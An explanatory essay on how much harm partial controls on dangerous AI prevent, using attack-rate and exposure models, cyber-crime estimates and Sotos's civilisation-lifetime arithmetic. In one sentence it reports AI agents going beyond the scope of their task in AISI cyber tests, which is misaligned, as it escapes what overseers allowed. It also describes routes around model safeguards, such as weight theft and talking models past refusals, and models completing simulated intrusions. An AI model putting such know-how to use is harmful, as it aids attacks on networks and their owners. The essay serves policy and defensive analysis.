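# Expected harm when controls on dangerous AI are leaky

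## What it means for a control to leak

A leaky control limits who has a dangerous AI capability, how strong it is or how fast it spreads, without ending access. An AI system that is good at programming or biology can help with ordinary work in those fields, but it can also help someone break into a power company's network or make a pathogen. Governments and AI companies therefore restrict access to the most capable systems, to the chips that run them, and to the abilities that worry them. Very few of these controls keep everybody out, because people smuggle chips, steal files, talk a model past its refusals, or wait until a free model can do the same thing.

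Five kinds of control come up most often. Chip export controls limit foreign sales of the specialised processors used to train and run large models. Protecting model weights means guarding the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model, because anyone with a copy can run the model and remove the developer's protections. Safeguards in the model include training that leads it to refuse dangerous requests and filters that block them. Trusted access limits a model's sensitive abilities to users whose identity and purpose have been checked. Licensing requires government permission to build or distribute a powerful model.

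### The all-or-nothing argument

People often treat controls on dangerous AI as either working or not, and some argue that a control works only if it is total. The policy researcher Helen Toner describes and rejects this argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The argument starts from the premise that AI will keep improving at coding and research, so that at some point it becomes much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new bioweapon. Many people, including terrorist groups, would already like to do so. If any one of them is enough to cause a catastrophe, the argument goes, then a control with a gap has failed, and only complete denial of access will do.

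The other version is that control is useless because it can never be total. Few people say this outright, but milder forms are common. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI, the United States needs to build a robust digital immune system* (2025) grants that export controls may slow competitors, but objects that they cannot keep up with a technology that is easy to copy. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* argues that the question is now less whether adversaries can "ever" obtain computing power and more whether defenders can harden the systems already in use. The word "ever" makes total denial the test, which no export control could pass.

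Both versions leave out how much harm a partial control prevents. It could be very little. If thousands of people would carry out an attack as soon as they could, a control that stops nine in ten of them still leaves hundreds. But the amount has to be worked out for each case, since it doesn't follow from the fact that the control leaks.

The Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons, leaked badly but may still have done a lot. The Soviet Union violated it on a large scale. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology*, an article in the journal *Orbis*, argues that the treaty probably cut the impact of these weapons greatly, because only one state, Syria, has recently claimed to have them and scientists could not admit to working on them. This evidence is thin, since public claims are a poor guide to the number of secret programmes, and some states may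 have given up germ weapons because they saw little military use for them. Still, the treaty could have prevented many programmes despite one enormous breach.

### What a control can reduce

A control can reduce the number of people able to attack. Suppose a company offers a model's virology skills only to users who can show that they work in a laboratory. This keeps out an extremist with a new anonymous account, but not one with a real laboratory job.

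A leaky control can reduce capability, meaning how much an attacker can do with what gets through. A group that smuggles in a few dozen chips when it wanted thousands can still run a model, but only a smaller one or fewer copies, so it can search fewer networks for a way in.

A leaky control can also slow attackers down. If a developer prevents thieves from stealing the weights of its newest model, an attacker may have to wait until someone publishes an equally capable free model. Toner calls the interval between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Everyone eventually gets the capability, but the control's benefit includes the attacks prevented during the delay and whatever defenders accomplished in that time.

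Most controls do more than one of these things. Chip export controls weaken some buyers, delay others, and keep the poorest out altogether.

### Hardening

Hardening is defensive work, spread over many targets and institutions, that makes an attack less likely to succeed or less damaging. For example, a hospital can patch its servers and keep offline backups, and an office can filter its air. These measures help no matter who the attacker is or where the tools came from, whereas controls affect who can attack.

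The idea is close to adaptation, which Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) describe in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* as reducing the expected harm from "a given level of diffusion" of an AI capability. They argue for adaptation because limiting diffusion becomes less feasible as more developers build advanced AI, and because it blocks good uses along with bad ones.

The line between controls and resilience isn't always clear. Companies that synthesise DNA to order can screen out customers who ask for dangerous sequences. People on both sides of the debate about AI control cite this practice, some as a model for restricting AI and others as an example of building resilience. By the definitions here it is a control, because it limits who can get the materials, but it restricts DNA rather than AI.

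Hardening is partial too, but people seem to find this much easier to accept. They don't usually call an air filter useless because some transmission continues. In *My response to AI 2027*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2025) guesses that better air could cut transmission of airborne disease fourfold, promptly telling infected people to stay home could cut it threefold, and stronger immune defences in the airways could cut it by a factor of one and a half. Multiplied together, these make an eighteenfold cut. An outbreak dies out once each patient infects fewer than one other person on average, so several leaky measures together can stop a disease completely. Buterin thinks his measures would stop even measles, though a measles patient in an unprotected population infects roughly 12 to 18 people, so an eighteenfold cut would be only just enough.

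### Four symbols

All the later calculations use four symbols. N is the number of capable actors: the people, groups or states that could carry out the attack in question with the tools they can get. The per-actor risk, p, is the chance that one of them carries out a successful attack in a year. The attack rate, λ (lambda), is the expected number of successful attacks a year:

λ = N × p

The reduction factor R is the number of capable actors without the control divided by the number with it. If the control changes nothing else, the attack rate falls to N × p / R, so the control prevents a fraction 1 − 1/R of expected attacks.

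For illustration, suppose 400 capable actors each have a 0.5% chance of a successful attack in a year. Without a control, λ is 2 attacks a year. With R = 10 it is 0.2, or one attack every five years on average. With R = 100 it is 0.02, or one every fifty years.

| Control (illustrative) | Capable actors | Expected attacks a year | Share prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 400 | 2 | 0% |
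| R = 10 | 40 | 0.2 | 90% |
| R = 100 | 4 | 0.02 | 99% |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The all-or-nothing argument gives the first three rows the same score.

The simple formula treats the actors who get past the control as average, but a control tends to stop weak actors more often than strong ones. A control that reduces actors' capability lowers p, and it also lowers N because the attack becomes infeasible for some of them. A control that slows actors down lowers N only temporarily. Hardening lowers both p and the damage from each successful attack, which λ doesn't count.

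### Three views of the leaks

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang make the firmest case for lasting control. They want states to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium and to keep weaponizable AI away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states. For rivalry between great powers, they rely on deterrence instead. Sellers of high-end chips would need a licence naming the recipient, and inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. Firmware would let a chip estimate which country it is in from signal delays, and switch itself off if it is somewhere it shouldn't be. AI companies would guard their model weights against insiders and well-funded terrorists. Refusal training, filters, monitoring and identity checks for users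 would add further layers, so that a request that got past one could still be stopped by the next.

They expect controls to leak. The firmware features "are not intended to achieve perfect security" but to reduce the expected number of working smuggled chips, which is an argument in terms of R. They also think it implausible to make weights safe from a superpower's spies. The attempt could take years, and it would drive out the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. The one leak they refuse to accept is the publication of weights that could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. Nobody can recall a published file, so they propose an international ban on releasing models with the skill of an expert virologist.

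Hardening gets a smaller role because they think attackers have the advantage in the two areas that worry them most. A pathogen copies itself while scientists are still looking for a treatment. An attacker needs only one flaw to get into power and water systems, which may run unpatched software for years or decades.

The plan's weak point is that one developer in one country can undo much of it everywhere by publishing a sufficiently capable model in breach of it. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that China has its own reasons to keep such models from terrorists, just as America's rivals had reasons to secure their fissile material. They cite the American programme that helped to contain unsecured Soviet uranium and chemical weapons. That is decent evidence that enemies can share an interest in control, but weaker evidence that control will hold, because AI models, unlike uranium, become cheaper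 to copy every year.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, base their objection on that difference. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses "nonproliferation" for any policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI. They think such policies can't feasibly be enforced. Training methods are already public, costs keep falling, and malicious actors can ignore licences, so a regime that works today will need harsher measures later. They also argue that control creates a single point of failure, because if everyone's defence is that attackers lack the model, one theft of its weights removes that defence for everyone. In a 2026 essay for the same institute, they estimate that what is publicly available trails the frontier by a few months at most.

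They expect N to stay low for a few months and then jump back all at once. If so, the only benefits of a control with a huge R today would be the attacks it prevented and any preparation done in those months.

They do not say that leaky controls are worthless. They call chip export controls a modest intervention on which reasonable people can disagree, and they allow that testing models before release could give defenders time and that restricting access might help in the short run. They oppose "extraordinary" intervention, which they describe as a spectrum. A measure is more extraordinary if it acts on anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, if it burdens companies instead of the people who do the damage, and if it bypasses normal lawmaking.

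Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative is resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand and adapt to harm. Most of it is hardening in the sense used here, including bug bounties, AI-assisted security testing for schools and hospitals, and early warning systems. Their best evidence comes from computer security, where automated tools for finding software flaws outperformed unaided humans years ago. Anyone could download these tools, and they became a standard part of defence. But Kapoor and Narayanan concede that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines for a period in the early internet, and that resilience needs coordinated work by many agencies, which the American federal government does badly. Their warning that the damage will be greater "when the dam eventually breaks" also depends on the premise that defenders prepare less with the control in place than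 they would have without it. If defenders prepare just as much, the delay is a benefit to weigh against the control's disadvantages.

Narayanan and Kapoor raise a more basic objection, which applies to the arithmetic above. They argue that estimates of AI risk are personal judgements that can differ by orders of magnitude, because there is no record of similar past events and no precise model to base them on. This is largely right for N and p, so any values given for them here are illustrations. The objection is weaker for R because R is a ratio. In the simple model, a tenfold control prevents 90% of expected attacks whether there would have been two a year or one a century without it. But whether that reduction justifies the control depends on N and p, so the objection still applies to that question.

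Buterin's position is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's than to Hendrycks's, but he also proposes a very large control. Fortune (2023) described his first essay on the subject as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, explains that the name stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that favour defence without giving more power to a central authority. He later said he prefers defences that "armor the sheep" to ones that "hunt down all the wolves".

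If advanced AI proved to be an imminent danger and legal liability too weak a remedy, Buterin would want the means to cut the world's available computing power by roughly 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an authorisation each week. He would deliberately leave the last few per cent, because removing it would mean putting kill switches in people's laptops and coercing small countries. He says the scheme has holes and is a stopgap, since what needs a supercomputer now will probably run on a laptop five years later. The tenfold to hundredfold cut is in computing power, so it is not an R. It would fall on everyone, and Buterin worries more about superintelligent AI and the armed forces that might build it than about many small attackers.

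He also thinks that some spread of capability is good for safety. In his reply to *AI 2027*, he argues that defence is hopeless in exactly those worlds where one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. He calls his arguments speculative, and this one assumes that the strong actor is the threat, so it is much weaker when the threat is a lone poisoner or a ransomware gang. But it does identify a drawback that R leaves out, because a control that shuts out nine-tenths of possible attackers may also shut out people who would have used the same models to find and fix vulnerabilities.

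## Expected harm as attempts, success and damage

The attack rate λ counts successful attacks, so a stolen email account and a week-long power cut each count as one. Anyone who wants to judge a control by the harm it prevents also needs to know how much damage each attack does. The standard method takes each route an attacker could use, such as phishing or ransomware, and multiplies three estimates:

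expected harm = attempts a year × chance of success × damage per success

The sum over all routes is the expected harm for the year. Some of it would happen anyway, because criminals phished and extorted people long before chatbots existed. The harm that AI adds on each route is therefore a difference:

added harm = (attempts × success × damage, with AI) − (attempts × success × damage, without AI)

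*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to compare the points at which AI companies call a model's hacking ability dangerous. AI can increase expected harm by raising the number of attempts, the chance of success, or the damage per success.

The subtraction matters because people shut out by a control on AI can still attack as they did before, so even a perfect control removes only the harm that AI adds. Hardening targets can reduce total harm, including harm from attacks made without AI.

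### From attempts to actors

The number of attempts is the number of capable actors, N, times the attempts that each makes on average. The per-actor risk p therefore has two parts:

p = attempts per actor × chance of success

expected harm = N × p × damage per success

In the illustrative case of 400 actors with a p of 0.5%, each might try once a year with a 0.5% chance of success, or five times a year with a 0.1% chance each time. Either way λ is 2, and if each success does an illustrative $1 billion of damage, expected harm is $2 billion a year. A control with R = 10 lowers it to $200 million.

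For rare attacks it makes no difference whether p is a probability or an average number of successes. But a ransomware gang can succeed dozens of times a year, and a probability can't exceed one, so for common crimes p has to be the average.

The equation also counts one attack that does $1 billion of damage as equal to a thousand that do $1 million each. This is reasonable for fraud but less so for catastrophes, where people may care more about the probability of at least one attack.

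### Attacks as chains of steps

An attack usually needs several steps to succeed, so analysts estimate the chance of each step, given that the earlier ones worked, and multiply these chances together. For a break-in at a company, Anterola and colleagues take their values from a ransomware scenario in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025). The attacker gets in (60%), runs code (50%), gains higher privileges (70%), moves to other machines (65%), collects data (90%), gets it out (85%) and profits from it (80%). Although each step has at least a 50% chance of working, all seven work only about 8% of the time.

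Because the chances of success at each step multiply, raising any one of them raises the chance of completing the chain by the same proportion. As an illustration, if AI raised the chance of getting in from 60% to 90%, the chance of completing the chain would rise by half, to about 12.5%. But if any step stays nearly impossible, the overall chance stays close to zero.

Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection. They expect language models to help most where the barrier is information, and less with acquiring materials, stabilising the agent and spreading it. Some of these stages can be completed by more than one route, so an estimate that considers only one is too low. For example, if two independent routes each had a 20% chance of working, there would be a 36% chance that at least one worked. Anterola and colleagues put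 no figures on attempts or damage for biological attacks because they consider the evidence too thin, and the only total they calculate is for cyber attacks.

### An estimate for cyber attacks

Their calculation starts from $500 billion a year of cybercrime damage worldwide without AI. The figure comes from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who scaled up British and American surveys of victims and used security spending as a further check. It includes losses, clean-up and defence, but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, about a thirtieth as much, which Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound.

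They divide the $500 billion among ten routes, two for each attacker tier, and ask what would happen if a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, were on a public API. An API is a service that lets customers' software send requests to a model.

The calculation for one route, ransomware against large companies, starts with 50,000 attempts a year without AI. Half succeed, and each success costs $4 million, so the annual harm is $100 billion. AI adds 10% to the number of attempts, or 5,000, and 60% of those succeed, which adds 3,000 successes and $12 billion of harm.

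| Attacker tier | Routes | Harm without AI ($bn a year) | Added by AI on a public API ($bn a year) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AT1 | Phishing, off-the-shelf malware | 120 | 26.4 |
| AT2 | Business email fraud, ransomware against small firms | 140 | 23.3 |
| AT3 | Ransomware and data theft against large firms | 150 | 18.0 |
| AT4 | Unknown software flaws, attacks through suppliers | 60 | 0.2 |
| AT5 | Disruption of infrastructure, national-scale compromise | 30 | 0.01 |
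| Total | | 500 | 67.9 |

The authors chose these inputs to illustrate the method and warn against using them for release decisions.

The 60% success rate has the most direct evidence of any input. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated 32-step attack called The Last Ones, which Mythos Preview completed in 6 of 10 attempts. But the test simulates a small, undefended company network with the attacker already inside, so 60% is probably far too high for real attempts against large firms. The chain of steps above gives an estimate of 8% for the same quantity. Anterola and colleagues point out this sevenfold gap but do not resolve it.

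Most of the $67.9 billion has little to do with what makes Mythos Preview unusual. By the paper's figures, a model that never completed the simulation would still add $49.9 billion, mostly through phishing and fraud. The paper measures added harm against a world without AI. If weaker models are already open to everyone, it is better to compare a control on Mythos Preview with a world that has those models, and then even a perfect control prevents at most about $18 billion a year.

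### The exposure scalar

The $67.9 billion assumes that anyone can use the model. To estimate harm under other release conditions, Anterola and colleagues multiply by an exposure scalar, the harm under a given release condition divided by the harm under open public access to the same model. They build it from five parts:

exposure = access × capability retained × throughput × detection failure + leakage

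Access is the share of attackers who can get in. Capability retained is how much of the model's dangerous ability they can still use, and throughput is how much they can do with it. Detection failure is the share of misuse that the developer misses. Leakage covers routes around the whole system, such as theft of the weights.

Suppose a control lets in 10% of attackers, leaves them 80% of their ability and half their throughput, and misses half their misuse. Multiplying these gives 0.02, and leakage of 0.005 raises exposure to 0.025. Harm therefore falls fortyfold, although the number of attackers falls only tenfold. Even if the developer admitted nobody, leakage would keep exposure at 0.005, so harm could fall at most 200-fold.

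Each attacker tier has its own scalar, since skilled attackers get through identity checks more easily. The results for all tiers add up to the following totals at three values of the baseline.

| Release condition | Exposure (public API = 1) | Added harm, $100bn baseline | Added harm, $500bn baseline | Added harm, $1,000bn baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open weights | 2 | $27.2bn | $135.8bn | $271.6bn |
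| Public API | 1 | $13.6bn | $67.9bn | $135.8bn |
| Safety-filtered API | 0.58 | $7.9bn | $39.3bn | $78.7bn |
| Trusted access | 0.005 | $0.06bn | $0.32bn | $0.63bn |
| Internal use only | near 0 | under $0.01bn | under $0.01bn | under $0.01bn |

Open weights double the harm because users can also retrain the model and build it into their own tools. Safety filters prevent slightly less than half of the harm. Trusted access cuts harm by a factor of about 210, by far the largest reduction short of keeping the model inside the company.

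### The 68-fold requirement

The table can also be run backwards, from an acceptable level of harm to the control that would achieve it. Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion a year as their benchmark:

maximum exposure = $1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion = 0.0147

Controls would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access, a reduction by a factor of about 68. With a benchmark of $500 million, they would have to cut it to 0.74%, a reduction by a factor of 136.

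They take the $1 billion benchmark from California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that counts an incident as catastrophic if it causes more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. That threshold applies to a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up largely of small frauds. They acknowledge the mismatch and use the benchmark only for its order of magnitude.

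A control that achieved only a tenfold cut would miss the 68-fold requirement, but on the same figures it would still prevent about $61 billion of harm a year, so the requirement should not be treated as another all-or-nothing test.

### How far to trust the numbers

The weakest inputs are the exposure scalars. Anterola and colleagues call them "uncited author priors", meaning their own guesses, and describe the resulting percentages as targets for auditors to check. A real estimate would require data on how often identity checks admit the wrong person, how often users get around a model's refusals, how often criminals take over legitimate accounts, and how well a company guards its weights. So the table can't show that any existing trusted-access programme achieves a 210-fold cut. Anterola and colleagues make strong claims only about the public API.

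The baseline has a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Everything else scales with it, so the required cut could be anywhere from about 14-fold to 136-fold. The authors chose the division into ten routes themselves and adjusted it until it added up to $500 billion, so it is an assumption that phishing and fraud account for most of the harm. The calculation treats the routes as separate, but they overlap, since criminals use stolen passwords to plant ransomware.

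The authors count no benefit from the defensive use of AI, although the same models can find and patch flaws. To test this, they applied offsets to the AT1 and AT2 routes, where they judged AI defences to be most mature but did not measure it. An offset of 25% lowers the total to $55.5 billion, 50% to $43.1 billion and 75% to $30.7 billion. If defenders cancelled all the added harm on those routes, $18.25 billion would remain, and the required cut would be about 18-fold.

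One simplification instead lowers the estimate. The calculation applies the higher success rates only to the extra attempts, so a gang already running ransomware attacks is assumed to get no better at them. If every attempt on the AT1 to AT3 routes succeeded at those rates, the same inputs would give about $164 billion.

The finding that public access exceeds the $1 billion benchmark is harder to overturn, because it takes three favourable assumptions at once, though none of them is absurd. Public access still adds $13.6 billion with the lowest baseline, and about $3.7 billion if AI defence is also perfect on the AT1 and AT2 routes. The total falls below $1 billion, to roughly $550 million, only if the success rate is also 8% instead of 60%.

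### Models that have passed the calibration level

Mythos Preview is no longer the most capable model at hacking. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes it as a modest improvement on cyber benchmarks.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra seem to have gone further than Mythos Preview. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulation, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way through. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, technology journalist Vishal Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The comparison with Mythos Preview is indirect because AISI had not yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy.

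According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the simulated network had automated protection but no security team to respond. AISI had also turned off the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but did not successfully attack any fully hardened targets.

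Raising the success rate at the AT3 level from 60% to 100% changes total expected harm surprisingly little, from $67.9 billion to about $80 billion. The assumption about AT4 is more open to question. Anterola and colleagues assume that only 1% of the extra attempts there succeed, because they expect AI to draw in unskilled newcomers who mostly fail. If those attempts succeeded as often as they assume experienced attackers' attempts do (20% on one route and 10% on the other), AT4 would add $3 billion instead of $0.24 billion. In this illustration, the increase alone would exceed the $1 billion benchmark.

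OpenAI said it would at first limit Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers. That is closer to trusted access, so the public-API figures don't describe how OpenAI released Astra.

### Nine scenarios

Work by Murray and colleagues gives some idea of whether AI matters more for the number of attempts, N, or for their chance of success, p. They built nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each, they estimated the number of actors, the attempts per actor, the chance of success and the damage. They then asked how these estimates would change for attackers with unrestricted access to the best AI of 2025, judged by its scores on two hacking benchmarks.

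AI increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing. Expected harm appeared to fall in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, but part of that fall came from the method. The estimators gave narrower ranges for attackers with AI than the original estimates had, which removed the most expensive outcomes and lowered the average.

To see which factor drove the change in harm, the researchers compared the logarithms of the increases, since the logarithms of multiplied factors add up. If AI doubled both the number of actors and their chance of success, harm would rise fourfold and each factor would get half the credit. No factor dominated across the scenarios, and one that was crucial in one scenario could be insignificant in another, or even fall. Counting actors therefore captures only one of several ways in which AI raises harm, and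 a control that weakens the model or slows its users acts on the others.

This is fairly weak evidence. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues prompted a language model to answer as five different security experts, and one human checked the results. Where both humans and the model made estimates, the humans expected much larger increases, sometimes more than ten times as large, so the estimates for the other eight scenarios may be too low. The study also leaves out defenders' responses and the safeguards on AI models.

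### Volume without people

The hardest objection to counting actors is that AI agents may break the link between the number of attackers and the number of attacks. Human hackers need sleep, and a gang can run only so many operations at once. If software can carry out an attack from start to finish, one person with enough computing power could make as many attempts as thousands of people do now. Anterola and colleagues treat extra attempts as a percentage of existing ones, but they warn that the number of attempts may come to depend on what AI can do instead of how many people want to attack.

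The economics make this plausible. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) considers a skilled criminal limited mainly by human labour. Once agents supply that labour, the criminal can profit even if nearly all attempts fail, provided they are cheap and numerous. Help Net Security reports that in AISI's results, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. At roughly that price, $1 million buys about 6,000 runs, which eleven agents working around the clock could finish in a year. By comparison, Anterola and colleagues assume that AI adds only 5,000 ransomware attempts against large companies a year worldwide.

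A real attack would cost more than the AISI runs, which began inside the network and ended when the model had the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. A criminal also has to find a way in, avoid a security team that is watching, and collect the money. In the scenarios of Murray and colleagues, attempts per actor were never the largest source of added harm. The simulated experts' explanation was similar, in that attackers who do more run a greater risk of arrest and need more infrastructure. But those estimates date from 2025, before any model had completed The Last Ones, so they are a poor guide to what Astra makes possible.

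Some attempts may have no human attacker. OpenAI disclosed that in August 2026 AISI told it about a cyber test in which agents had gone beyond the scope of their task. Two of the 19 such events involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. These happened in controlled simulations, but an estimate of attempts based on the number of capable people would miss similar events outside simulations.

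The objection weakens estimates of total harm more than estimates of what a control achieves. If agents let every attacker make a hundred times as many attempts, a control with an R of 10 still prevents 90% of the harm, because R is a ratio. But this no longer holds when attempts are unevenly distributed. Suppose 90 attackers can each spend $1,000 on computing and 10 can each spend $100,000. A control that stops all 90 small spenders has an R of 10, but it removes only about 8% of the money and, if every attempt costs the same, about 8% of the attempts.

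The reply also fails if the actors who keep access sell attacks to those who lost it. Ransomware groups already divide the work this way, with some criminals selling stolen logins to others. In either case, a limit on throughput, such as a cap on how many agents one account can run, could prevent more harm than further cutting the number of users.

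## Why ten times fewer attackers may not make an attack much less likely

A control with an R of 10 prevents 90% of expected attacks, provided the actors who get past it are no more dangerous than average. But the chance of at least one attack falls by less than 90%. If ten attacks would have succeeded this year and the control stops nine of them, one still succeeds.

### The chance of at least one success

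It is easiest to start with the chance that nobody succeeds. In a given year each capable actor fails, or never tries, with probability 1 − p. Suppose the actors are independent, so that one actor's success has no bearing on another's. The chance that all N of them fail is then 1 − p multiplied by itself N times, and the rest is the chance of at least one successful attack:

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^N

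When p is small, 1 − p is almost equal to e^(−p), where e is the constant 2.718. The formula then simplifies to

chance of at least one ≈ 1 − e^(−λ)

where λ is the attack rate, N × p. A thousand actors with a 1% chance each are therefore about as dangerous as ten thousand with a 0.1% chance each. It also means that hardening, which lowers p, acts on the same quantity as a control that lowers N.

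The table uses an illustrative p of 1% a year.

| Capable actors | Expected attacks a year (λ) | Chance of at least one in a year | Average wait for the first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 10 | 99.996% | about five weeks |
| 100 | 1 | 63% | one year |
| 10 | 0.1 | 9.6% | ten years |

Cutting the number of actors from 1,000 to 100 lowers the chance of an attack by 37 percentage points. Cutting it from 100 to 10 lowers the chance by 54 points, although it stops only 90 people instead of 900. With 1,000 actors, most of the attacks that a control prevents would have happened in a year that already had one, so preventing them doesn't change whether there was an attack that year. This is called saturation. It occurs when at least one successful attack is so likely that removing many actors barely changes the probability.

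The effect of a tenfold cut depends on where λ starts. The chance of an attack falls by the most percentage points when λ starts at about 2.6, from 92% to 23%. If λ starts at 100, the chance stays above 99.99%. If λ starts at 0.1, the chance falls from 9.6% to 1%. That is only about 9 points but nearly a tenfold reduction, because the chance of an attack almost equals λ when λ is small.

So a disappointing result from the first tenfold cut is a poor reason to give up on the next one, which may achieve more. Under the formula, a given level of safety can always be reached without a total ban, though the cuts needed are large. Starting from ten expected attacks a year, an R of about 14 lowers the chance of an attack to 50%, an R of 95 lowers it to 10%, and an R of just under 1,000 lowers it to 1%.

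### Waiting times

The last column of the table doesn't saturate. If actors can strike at any time and the attack rate stays steady, the average wait for the first success is 1/λ years, so cutting the number of attackers tenfold makes the wait ten times longer, however many there were to begin with.

Hydrologists use the same arithmetic for floods. As the US Geological Survey explains in *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, a 100-year flood has a 1 in 100 chance of happening in any year, so such floods come 100 years apart on average. Two can still come in successive years. The chance of at least one in a century is 63%, the same as the chance that at least one of 100 attackers succeeds in a year if each has a 1% chance that year.

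People misread average waits for attacks in the same way. With ten capable actors, the average wait is ten years, but there is still almost a 10% chance of an attack in the first year. A few very long waits pull the average up, so half the time the first successful attack comes within about 70% of the average wait, or about seven years here.

### One attack or the total harm

The chance of at least one attack is different from the total expected harm, but people discussing leaky controls often switch between the two without saying so.

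Total harm is the right measure for losses that people survive and that keep happening. A hospital locked out of its records by ransomware eventually gets them back, and the next month another gang attacks another hospital. A control that cuts the number of gangs from 1,000 to 100 might leave it very likely that some hospital is attacked this year, but it still spares nine out of ten of the hospitals that would otherwise have been attacked.

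For a catastrophe that nobody recovers from, the chance of at least one attack is a better measure. If an engineered pandemic ended civilisation, a second one would add nothing to the harm, so preventing only later attacks would not help. If λ starts at 10, a control that cuts it tenfold removes 37% of the year's risk, not 90%.

Even then, the one-year figure leaves out how long a civilisation survives. In the illustrative table, a civilisation with 1,000 people able to destroy it lasts five weeks on average, while one with ten such people lasts ten years. Both are probably destroyed eventually if nothing else changes, but the second gets about ten more years of ordinary life, during which something else might change.

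Many possible attacks fall between these cases. A pandemic that killed ten million people would be irreversible for the victims, but the world could recover, and a second pandemic would kill more people. For such attacks, the total harm is still the better guide, with extra weight on the largest losses if people care more about avoiding them.

### Sotos's model of how long civilisations last

John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, applied this arithmetic to the irreversible case in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019). He wanted to estimate L, the average lifetime of a civilisation in the Drake equation, which astronomers use to guess how many civilisations in the galaxy could communicate with each other. He worried that biotechnology might give thousands or millions of people a power that very few had held before.

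In the model, E is the number of people or groups able to end civilisation, and P is the chance that each of them does so in a given year. These correspond to N and p here, with "success" meaning the end of civilisation. The chance that civilisation survives y years is (1 − P)^(E × y). Its median lifetime, which it has an even chance of outliving, is about 0.7 ÷ (E × P), and its average lifetime is just below 1 ÷ (E × P).

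Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, sets P, the yearly chance that any one capable person ends civilisation, at one in a million. With 3,000 capable molecular biologists, the median lifetime of civilisation is then 231 years, and with 30,000 it is 23 years. As a rough count of people with the relevant skills, he uses the approximately 180,000 people who each published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If all of them had the ability, the median would be 3.8 years.

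He also calculates that adding a 3,001st biologist shortens the median by 28 days, and adding a 30,001st by less than seven hours. He concludes that a hostile superintelligent machine would add little danger to a world in which many people could already end civilisation. Because of this saturation, stopping one of 30,000 actors adds less than seven hours to the median, but stopping 27,000 of them adds 208 years. A government that judged each arrest or refused licence separately would wrongly think its control was worthless.

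The period also matters. The next table applies illustrative controls to Sotos's largest count.

| Control (illustrative) | Capable actors | Median lifetime | Chance of collapse within 10 years | Chance of collapse within 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 180,000 | 3.85 years | 83% | almost 100% |
| R = 10 | 18,000 | 38.5 years | 16% | 83% |
| R = 100 | 1,800 | 385 years | 1.8% | 16% |

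Cutting the number of attackers tenfold lowers the risk of an attack by 67 percentage points over ten years, but by only about 17 over a century. Two people may agree on every input and still disagree about how much the control helps, because they have different periods in mind.

The model is a weak forecast. P is an assumed value, which Sotos thinks is probably too low. Publishing five papers on genetic techniques is poor evidence that someone could make a civilisation-ending microbe, and nobody has shown that such a microbe is possible. The model also keeps E and P constant and leaves out any response by defenders. If the 180,000 count and the one-in-a-million chance had both been right since 2015, civilisation would have had only about a one in seven chance of reaching late 2026. Its survival counts only somewhat against those inputs, since nobody would be here to notice if it had ended.

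Sotos also points out that if other actors already make collapse 99% likely over some period, a new threat can add at most 1 percentage point. For the same reason, even a control that stopped every attacker who needs AI would do little to reduce the chance of a catastrophe if enough people could cause one without it.

He recommends reducing both the number of people who can trigger a catastrophe and the chance that each does. He points out that limits of both kinds have contained the nuclear threat for 75 years.

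### When nobody knows the per-actor risk

All of this assumes that p is known and that actors are independent. Sotos shows that differences between actors cause little error. An actor with three times the usual chance counts as three actors, and the approximation is good as long as no actor's chance is above about 10% a year.

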